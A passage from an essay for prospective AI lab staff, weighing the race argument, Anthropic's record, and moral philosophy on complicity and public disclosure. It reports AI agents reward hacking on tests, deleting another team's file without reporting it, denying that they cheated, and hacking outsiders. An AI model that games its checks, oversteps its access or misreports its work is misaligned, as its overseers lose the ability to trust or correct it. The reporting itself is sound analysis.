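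The comparison with AI fails because deterrence would not work the same way. Rotblat wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, and for decades the two superpowers did deter each other. But a second superintelligence would not deter one that had escaped its makers' control. Amodei argues that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, but for that it would have to be able to stop the other system, because threatening that system's owner would not be enough.

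### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Vendrov (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* that understanding Anthropic requires imagining how the Los Alamos physicists felt after their first test. But the AI labs' version of the argument began with OpenAI, whose founders were more afraid of another company than of another country.

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI research company, in 2014. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work for the benefit of humanity. The email became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

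Google was a real rival, but it is less clear that it was careless. It had kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, partly because it worried about safety and its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, within four months. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, said of Google at the time, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Under the entry condition, a newcomer does harm if it raises its rivals' risk enough, and here the newcomer's partner boasted about hurrying a rival.

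To prevent such a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The charter suggested this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was close enough and shared its values, and it still competes with Anthropic and Google.

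OpenAI's other promises have a mixed record. It created a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed far more money for computing power than donors would give. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded that team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned.

OpenAI also led to more rivals, mostly founded by its own people. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each presented the new company as safer. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a single company from controlling AI, and they succeeded, but the result is a race between several labs that distrust one another.

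### What Anthropic's presence has improved

According to Amodei, Anthropic's founders believed that the total risk from AI could be lower with the company than without it. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that autumn and set off the race that Anthropic had declined to start. This supports premise 1, since Anthropic's restraint delayed public chatbots by months at most. It also shows that a lab can hold back a valuable product and survive.

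The clearest case of rivals copying Anthropic is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the nonprofit now called METR had also been promoting such policies, and governments were asking companies for them, so both companies might well have written something similar without Anthropic. Perhaps Anthropic mainly made the policies appear sooner and in more detail.

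Anthropic has also visibly influenced law, though it is hard to measure how much. Amodei says that it played a key part in SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden many state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

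Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Some ideas, such as pacing, were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the bill a company circulates shows what it is asking for. The dispute matters to anyone who counts policy influence as a benefit of a successful safety lab, because a richer lab gets more attention from lawmakers but also has more to gain from weak rules.

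CA23 lists commercial success as a help to policy influence, among six points in Anthropic's defence. Another is that making the world permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and Anthropic has one of the few complete plans for doing it. CA23 describes that plan as follows:

- Race to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control.
- Pause, and spend the lead over its rivals on alignment research.
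- Finish the rapid self-improvement of AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI.

This is CA23's reading of what Anthropic does, but Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Two more of CA23's points are weaker support than they seem. One is that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but someone who joins because AI could kill everyone doesn't think the risk is negligible. The other is that people today are not especially moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power for itself. But it would give the same reason to almost any group with a high opinion of its own values.

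CA23 still thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, mainly because the second step needs a lead that Anthropic may not have. Anthropic has just delayed its next model by six weeks or more, which is longer than the planned pause would last if CA23 is right that the lead will be less than a month. A pause that short could give researchers time to fix a specific fault they already understood, but it would be little help with a problem that needed a new idea, unless AI systems were by then doing the research many times faster than people do now.

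### What it has cost

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around August 2026. Zarkesh published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that November and updated it on 1 December. According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

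Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit for its safety precedents, its alignment research and its efforts to warn the public. The letter also praises recent sacrifices, including the training delay and the transfer of a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. But Zarkesh finds the company's overall effect hard to justify, for these reasons:

- It pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It helped Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.
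- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.
- Its hostile views of its competitors and of China made cooperation harder.

The letter gives no estimate of how much faster the race became, and OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to automate AI research. The fourth charge, which is more original, is that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to keep distrusting the other labs, because Anthropic uses that distrust to justify being at the frontier. Zarkesh was deeply unsettled by the thought that work done with pride might have made the world worse, and noticed the full extent of this bias only after leaving.

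If that is right, people at Anthropic are poorly placed to judge premise 2. An employee who concluded that OpenAI was reasonably careful would also have to doubt the case for their own job. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses a true olive branch, since labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But Zarkesh suspects that OpenAI may favor a loss-based limit because it would suit OpenAI.

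The most concrete evidence against Anthropic is the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, the third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

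The pragmatic argument makes a change like this likely. A company that joined because others would build the technology anyway will also expect them to continue if it pauses, so it can always argue that the world is safer if it keeps going. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop, it gave up almost nothing because its models were not yet dangerous enough to trigger the promise, but by 2026 keeping that promise could have meant losing the lead.

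Anthropic has since delayed training voluntarily, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the delay will last until at least January. An employee may find the delay reassuring, because the company acted when it saw a reason to. A rival can rely less on this restraint, since Anthropic alone decides whether another delay is worthwhile.

### The public charge and Anthropic's defence

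On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and has quietly weakened its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

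The organisers' announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the coalition rare. Soares, Krueger, Irving and Hofstadter signed, as did the founder of a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' main charges: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

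Such a mixed group is unlikely to share one commercial motive, which makes the charges harder to dismiss. But some signatories think Anthropic is too cautious and others think it is reckless, so their agreement is weaker evidence for any one of the charges. More importantly, the statement leaves open whether Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google. Its preamble describes them all as racing to build superintelligence and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as the safe one. The pragmatic argument requires only that Anthropic be the safest lab in the race, even if it is still unsafe, and that its good influence on the others make up for any speed it adds.

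Amodei had already answered several of these charges in October, in a public reply to Calvin, who had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. Four concerned its scale and speed: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and noted that they predated his call for pacing.

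He admitted that Anthropic could have handled three others better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to saying that Anthropic must win. In the letter, which it later walked back, the company blamed a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

Amodei then gave his own list of steps that had cost Anthropic money, including support for SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the Department of War, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that the steps were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

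Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic can be willing to give up revenue for safety, as Amodei's list shows, and still spend heavily to go faster, as Calvin's shows. The steps Amodei lists mostly make Anthropic's own models safer or keep them out of the wrong hands, while several of Calvin's items affect how fast every lab moves.

### Whether the labs differ in care

The safer a lab is than its rivals, the more harm it can do by speeding them up and still meet the entry condition. Suppose that a race without the lab carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that the lab has a 30% chance of winning. If its own risk is 40%, it meets the condition only if it raises its rivals' risk by less than about 4 points. If its own risk is 10%, it can raise theirs by up to 17 points. If it is no safer than its rivals, it fails the condition by raising their risk at all.

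There is no direct measure of a lab's risk, but outsiders can test its models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of "reward hacking", in which an AI agent games the way its success is judged instead of doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average rate for each of 20 models over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

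The figures below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's Ukrainian report on the tests (2026).

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

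OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Their models behave far better than Grok, which gives some support to premise 2 at those two companies. The results don't support the idea that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI. According to CA23, Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, but OpenAI's models cheated less on this test.

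The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is small, though. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, almost exactly Claude's rate. A single scenario could therefore account for most of that gap, but not for the one between Claude and Grok.

The cheating rates of Google's two models are further apart than those of the best models from any two companies in the table, so a model's rate doesn't depend only on which company made it. The Flash models are Google's cheaper line, and Google may have put less work into training this one not to cheat. An applicant comparing labs should look at everything each lab releases, not just its best model.

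Rates of cheating also depend on the test, so a ranking from one set of tasks and instructions may not hold for another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models with different instructions. The strictest instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters overall, but four of the models cheated more when told not to.

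Even a perfect measure of cheating would leave out most of what makes a lab careful, such as how well it protects its model weights, what it does with models it hasn't released, and whether it would stop training if that meant losing the lead. A company also has a commercial reason to fix cheating even if it doesn't care about extinction, because customers don't want agents that cheat. Gray Swan tests some other dangers separately, such as how easily users can get help with chemical weapons. In that test, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%.

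Cheating still matters for safety. Anthropic's researchers reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about what large teams of agents will do when they have more freedom. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and five months later an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

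## Consider the moral objections

Suppose the facts favor the applicant as much as possible. The rivals are real, the next candidate is more reckless, the applicant's care outweighs the speed they add, and they could do nothing better elsewhere. Premises 1 to 4 are then true, leaving only premise 5, that no moral rule forbids the work. That premise depends on whether "someone worse would do it" can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, using an example that closely resembles a lab job.

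### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

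Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness or suffering results from it, so they should tell George to accept. In a second example, a botanist named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to do it. Utilitarians should tell Jim to accept too. Williams thought they were wrong about George but probably right about Jim.

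So Williams was objecting to how utilitarians reach their answer, not claiming that people must avoid doing wrong whatever the consequences. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. George's opposition to these weapons then becomes one preference among many, and another man's enthusiasm for them is enough reason for George to work on them. Williams thought it absurd to expect a person to drop a commitment at the centre of his life whenever other people's projects changed which action would have the best outcome. He called this an attack on the person's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and what they care about most.

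How much the integrity objection matters to someone with a lab offer depends on their own commitments. It is strong for an engineer who has campaigned for a pause and would now be making models more capable. It barely applies to an engineer who has never objected to AI, although that engineer would do the same work and add the same risk. For someone who has spent a career trying to make AI safe, a safety job may be what their commitment calls for. Integrity can therefore give some worried people a reason to refuse, but it can't support a general rule against working at a lab.

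Williams left open why Jim's case differs from George's. He suggested that it might matter that the people at risk are standing in front of Jim, and asked how much of the objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, whoever does it. The cases also differ in that Jim knows what will happen either way, while George has only the older man's word that taking the job would slow the research. An AI applicant may believe that the stakes are higher than Jim's, but their evidence is usually more like George's. Williams also admitted that such examples arbitrarily exclude alternatives. George has no other job to go to, but most people who can get an offer from a frontier lab do.

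### Glover on making no difference

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the other side. He was a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and he thought the weapons scientist's excuse was harder to answer than it looks. He also saw that the same excuse could be used to defend working as a hired killer, or as chief torturer for the South African police, since somebody will always be willing to do the job.

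Glover began with a weaker excuse, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, a 10% risk of extinction is still harmful when several thousand lab employees each contribute a small part of it.

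The scientist's excuse is different, because the total harm really is the same if someone else takes the job. Some people answer it by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this didn't help, since a fair description of the act has to include the fact that another scientist would otherwise do it. He looked instead at the side effects of accepting:

- A scientist with scruples would probably find more useful work elsewhere than the rival would, so putting the scrupulous one in the weapons laboratory wastes a good scientist.
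- Accepting makes the field more respectable among colleagues who trust the scientist's judgement, while refusing on principle makes it slightly less so.
- Someone who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- Someone who accepts and secretly works slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to confine the habit to work.

Refusals can also encourage more refusals, which Glover called a spiral. If each refusal leads to an average of 0.5 more, a single refusal produces two in total, including the first. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. As the queue of applicants shrinks, "someone else will do it" stops being true. But a respected person who joins can start a spiral in the other direction, and Glover admitted that it is hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

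Glover also conceded that side effects don't always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. He therefore supports the pragmatic argument in some cases, although few people with offers from frontier labs are in that scientist's position.

He argued against Williams that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean often leave others worse off. He thought we confuse judging acts with judging characters. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire his horror of killing and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

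### What many people do together

Both philosophers were mostly discussing one person's choice. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In one of his examples, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be strange to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

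In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each turn a dial that adds an imperceptible amount of pain for each of a thousand victims. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in the New Statesman, calls Parfit's solution "not uncontentious". The solution implies that a torturer who adds an undetectable amount to a thousand victims' pain is as bad as one who causes a single victim agony. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, points out that Parfit's view rests mainly on intuitions about cases like the two gunmen, in which several acts are each enough to cause the harm.

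Hiring differs slightly from the shooting because only one applicant gets the job, and the others merely would have taken it. But the successful applicant's excuse still depends on the others being willing to do something the applicant thinks is wrong, since the work would not get done if everyone refused.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. On this view, an applicant should ask what difference their own choice might make, including any small chance that it makes a large difference. That is much closer to the pragmatic argument's method. Even in 1984 he rejected dividing a total harm equally among everyone who contributed. This counts against the earlier figure of 130,000 expected deaths per AI researcher, because on his view what matters is how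 much the risk would change if that researcher did something else.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed that two people who want the same outcome can get stuck with a result that neither can improve alone, as in the stag hunt. Consequentialism doesn't require two worried researchers at rival labs to stay, but it doesn't get them out either unless they can coordinate.

### Restraining a project or advancing it

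People are complicit in a wrong when they knowingly contribute to it, even if someone else is mainly to blame. How complicit an employee is depends more on what they do in the job than on why they took it. In Bernard Williams's example, a friend wants George, a chemist, to take a job in a weapons laboratory partly to hold the research back, but Williams still thought George should refuse.

An applicant can ask whether they would still do the work if every rival lab disappeared. A security engineer would still protect the model's weights, and an alignment researcher would still study existing models. But someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build would have no reason to train a larger model, because the rivals were the only justification for it. Security and alignment work mostly restrains the project or limits its damage, so it barely needs the excuse that someone else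 would do it. Someone who trains larger models advances the project every day and hopes their later influence will make up for it. A safety researcher can also be open about their aim, since the lab hired them for it, while an engineer who wanted to slow the lab down would have to hide theirs.

Refusing a job can also have bad results if the lab hires someone reckless instead. Consequentialists see no basic moral difference between causing a harm and allowing it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* lists this among the main issues in Williams's critique. Williams thought the difference mattered but was too unclear to decide hard cases. He put more weight on whose project led to the harm. In his example, if Jim refuses to kill one captive to save the others and the captain says Jim has left him no alternative, the captain is lying, because he can still let the captives go. A lab that builds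 recklessly after a careful engineer turns it down has likewise made its own choice. The engineer may regret the result, but the lab is mainly to blame.

### Whether the argument would excuse arms dealers

"It's happening anyway" would excuse almost any crime that enough people were willing to commit. Suppose a government that massacres protesters wants 10,000 rifles, and ten dealers could supply them at the same price. Each dealer can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing. If that were a good enough excuse, the sale would be innocent whoever made it, even though the ten dealers could have prevented it by all refusing.

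The full pragmatic argument excuses less, because premises 2 and 3 require the person to make things better. Suppose nine of the dealers would add landmines to the order and the tenth would sell only the rifles. If the rifles will kill 2,000 people whoever sells them and the mines would kill another 500, the tenth dealer saves 500 lives by winning the contract. This is uncomfortably similar to Jim's case. Many people would still condemn the sale, but they would have to explain why saving 500 lives doesn't justify it. They would also have good reason to doubt the dealer's account of himself, particularly if he kept the profit and had never supported an embargo.

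Glover's own example was the British defence of selling arms to South Africa, which was that someone else would sell them if Britain didn't. In 1977, two years after his paper, the United Nations Security Council made an arms embargo on the country mandatory. Some suppliers got around it, but it became less likely that another seller would replace one that refused. Governments acting together had weakened the excuse, which none of them could have done by considering only what its own refusal would achieve.

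### Risking everyone's life without asking

An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used the product or heard of the company. Many critics think it is wrong to impose a risk of death on billions of people without their consent, whatever the intended benefit.

The objection can't be that every imposed risk is wrong, because anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians at some risk. It has to depend on the size of the risk, and by that measure a single employee looks fairly innocent. An engineer whose work adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction exposes each person to roughly the same risk of death as an 80-mile drive in America. A 10% risk from the whole industry would be far more than people accept from bridges or aircraft. The objection is much stronger against the companies than against individual employees, unless employees share responsibility for what they do together,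 as Parfit thought in 1984.

It is sometimes reasonable to act on the consent that people would give if asked. Parfit (2002) imagines a lie that would save someone's life but would fail if the liar asked permission first. If the person would have agreed, Parfit thinks the lie is as innocent as one that helps to arrange a surprise party. AI companies can't easily appeal to this kind of consent, because nothing stops anyone from asking the public.

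The public's answer would depend on the question, though. Most people would presumably refuse to let a company take a 10% risk of killing them for the sake of its products. A careful lab could instead ask whether it may join a race that already endangers them, if joining lowers the risk. Jim's captives would agree to the equivalent, since each one's chance of dying falls from 100% to 5% if the captain picks the victim at random. Everyone also faces the same risk of extinction, so a lab that cuts it from 50% to 45%, as in the first example of the entry condition, makes everyone safer. People would still have a complaint against the race, but not against that lab for joining it. But the captives know the terms, whereas the public has to take the lab's word that the risk has fallen. In the same example, the risk rose to 52.5% if the rival hurried a little more.

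The benefits of AI don't justify the companies' conduct either. About 60 million people die each year, so even if a superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, getting it a year earlier would save only about that many lives. One extra percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million more deaths on average, counting only people alive today. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

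### Whether building it is wrong whatever the strategy

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, goes further and calls building a thing that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule even if the results are good. He says he isn't a deontologist but thinks the description fits. He was answering Alexander's criticism of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), Alexander's name for the view that worried companies and staff should stop now and warn the public. Mowshowitz also writes that a person needs "a damn good reason" to keep building, so he seems to have in mind a very strong presumption against it rather than an absolute ban.

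It matters a great deal how much worse causing harm is than allowing it. In the entry example, the careful company has a 50% chance of winning and a 30% risk if it does, so it causes 15 points of risk itself. Entering also cuts the risk from its rival from 50 points to 30, so the company causes 15 points to prevent 20. A consequentialist approves, because the total falls by 5. But Jim kills one person to prevent twenty killings, which is a far better ratio. Someone who thinks causing harm is several times worse than allowing it can consistently tell Jim to shoot and the company to stay out. To match Jim's ratio, the company would have to cut the risk if it wins from 30% to 2%.

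Consequentialists reply that 5 percentage points of extinction risk amount to 400 million deaths on average, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a rule. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a case for working inside the companies in an interview with Wiblin. He thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, and gives roughly even odds of things going well if humanity stays reckless. But he believes a frontier company can help in ways that outsiders can't, and that Anthropic is managing to race while putting safety first.

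Karnofsky also rejects the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, premise 1 is stronger, since rivals who want to race won't stop just because one company does. But the companies are also harder to excuse as victims of competition.

### Carlsmith's defence of joining Anthropic

Carlsmith accepts many of these objections but took the job anyway. When he explained his decision in November 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future, and wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have AI systems that are not yet superintelligent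 solve the problem in time.

He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk, and suspects that a delay of at least a few years would be better even for a purely selfish person. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might otherwise do it, though he thinks this justification also has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action.

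He defends Anthropic on the grounds that a frontier company can do some useful things better than others can, such as setting good norms for the industry, studying the most capable models and supporting regulation with some authority. He guesses that this outweighs the company's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is wary of any version of this defence that relies on Anthropic doing these things at a crippling cost to its business. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but notes that the comparison also depends on what its staff would be doing instead. He also rejects the idea that wanting every lab to stop obliges Anthropic to stop, since some developers say they would race regardless.

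Carlsmith doesn't base his decision on this verdict. He thinks a person can do good inside a harmful organisation, but that a new employee by default strengthens what it is already doing. His reason to expect otherwise in his case is that he would help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He acknowledges that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case improving it would achieve less.

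He says little about whether a moral rule forbids the work. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work on safety at AI companies. He argues that if this intuition is reliable, working at a company can't be wrong just because the company does more harm than good. Philosophers often argue this way, but the argument won't persuade anyone who has the opposite intuition. It also concerns only people who do safety work, so an engineer who trains larger models can't use it to justify the job.

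Carlsmith concedes that he will add to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, that his presence may lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, and that his pay may distort his judgement. He plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value. A reader of his post on the forum LessWrong asked why he would take shares at all, since a person who assesses Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. The question is fair, and refusing the shares would have been a simple way to make his judgement easier to trust.

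Another commenter thought the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and complained that it ignored the option of opposing the company, for example by working toward a treaty. Carlsmith does discuss that option. He supports global restraint, but thinks the world also needs progress on making AI safe, and that people inside a lab can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This works only if the lab is willing to be restrained. He thought Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. Three months after the post, the company gave up its commitment to pause, although it has since delayed a model by choice.

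## Decide whether to state your risk beliefs in public

Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic when he announced he was joining it. Few people who take lab jobs do this, even if they share his doubts, and some critics think their silence itself does serious harm. These critics propose a disclosure norm, under which lab staff who think their industry's work is gravely dangerous should say so publicly.

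The norm follows from the test Yudkowsky and Soares suggested, since anyone who builds AI only because others won't stop should want everyone to stop. Saying this in public doesn't commit anyone to stopping alone, so it is consistent with keeping the job. But if people who believe it never say it, outsiders will probably assume they are content with the race.

Employers have less reason than they might think to object when a researcher publicly calls for a rule that binds every lab. Such a rule would not make their lab fall behind, as adopting a burdensome precaution alone would.

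### Three statements about the risk

An insider can say "there is risk", "a coordinated stop would be better", or "please stop all of us, including me". Listeners learn very different things from these statements.

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as Time reported. That statement is compatible with almost any plan. A signatory could still ask for research money, or argue that their own lab must win before a careless one does.

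The second statement tells listeners which outcome the speaker would choose if it were available. In 2025 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it seemed really bad to race to superintelligence before anyone knew how to stop it killing everyone, and added, "I wish we could coordinate to not do that". Even this was ambiguous. One reader took Gao to mean that the labs should stop racing now and accept substantial losses. Another pointed out that someone who opposed any government ban could agree with all of it. Axios quotes Pachocki's remark in September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd. That is vaguer still, since hardly anyone defends doing so.

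The third statement calls for action that would end the speaker's own project. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sees a huge difference between labs that admit to lots of risk and labs that beg the world to shut everyone down, themselves included. He thinks a lab that builds AI only because its rivals are allowed to would naturally beg for that shutdown, so he finds it conspicuous that none does.

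The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that an October 2025 open letter had over 50,000 signatories. The letter calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. A lab employee who signs it is saying something close to the third statement, while most other signatories are asking for a ban on other people's work.

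### How silence misleads

Suppose a legislator gives even odds that people inside the labs are gravely worried. The legislator assumes that a worried insider would say so 60% of the time, and that an unworried one never would. An insider then comes to a meeting about AI policy and says nothing about grave danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

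P(worried | silent) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

If a worried insider has a 0.4 chance of staying silent and an unworried one always does, an insider's silence lowers the legislator's estimate from 50% to 29%.

But suppose career pressure means that worried insiders really speak only 5% of the time. They then stay silent almost as often as unworried ones, and the correct figure is

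P(worried | silent) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49

The estimate should hardly have moved. The insider told no lies, but the legislator's estimate is now 20 points too low.

The mistake grows with each insider who says nothing. The table treats every silence as a separate piece of evidence.

| Silent insiders | Legislator's estimate (assumes 60% would speak) | Correct estimate (5% would speak) |
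|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 49% |
| 5 | 1% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 37% |

After five meetings, the legislator is almost certain that the labs' staff see no grave danger, although the evidence is still close to even.

Soares says he has heard this kind of reasoning from several elected officials. Another advocate reports that some politicians, when told that experts see a risk of extinction, ask whether the experts support stopping or just want more money for their own projects. Both describe private conversations, so nobody can check how common the reaction is. The politicians' question is sensible, though, and the 2023 statement doesn't answer it.

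Legislators could correct the mistake if they knew how strong the pressure was. That would bring their estimate back to 49%, roughly where they started. To learn what insiders believe, they need some insiders to speak.

### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, in which social or career pressure leads people to state views in public that differ from their private ones. Staying silent while colleagues talk as if all is well is a mild form of it.

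People differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose a lab has 100 worried researchers. The first will speak whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up speaking. If the second researcher instead needs two others to speak first, the first speaks and nobody follows. A lab that appears to have a single crank can therefore have almost the same staff as one that appears to be in revolt.

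Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many dissidents. A slight increase in one person's willingness to speak can end a silence that had looked like consent. So employees at a quiet lab could stay quiet for years or start speaking out within a week, and their managers may not know which to expect.

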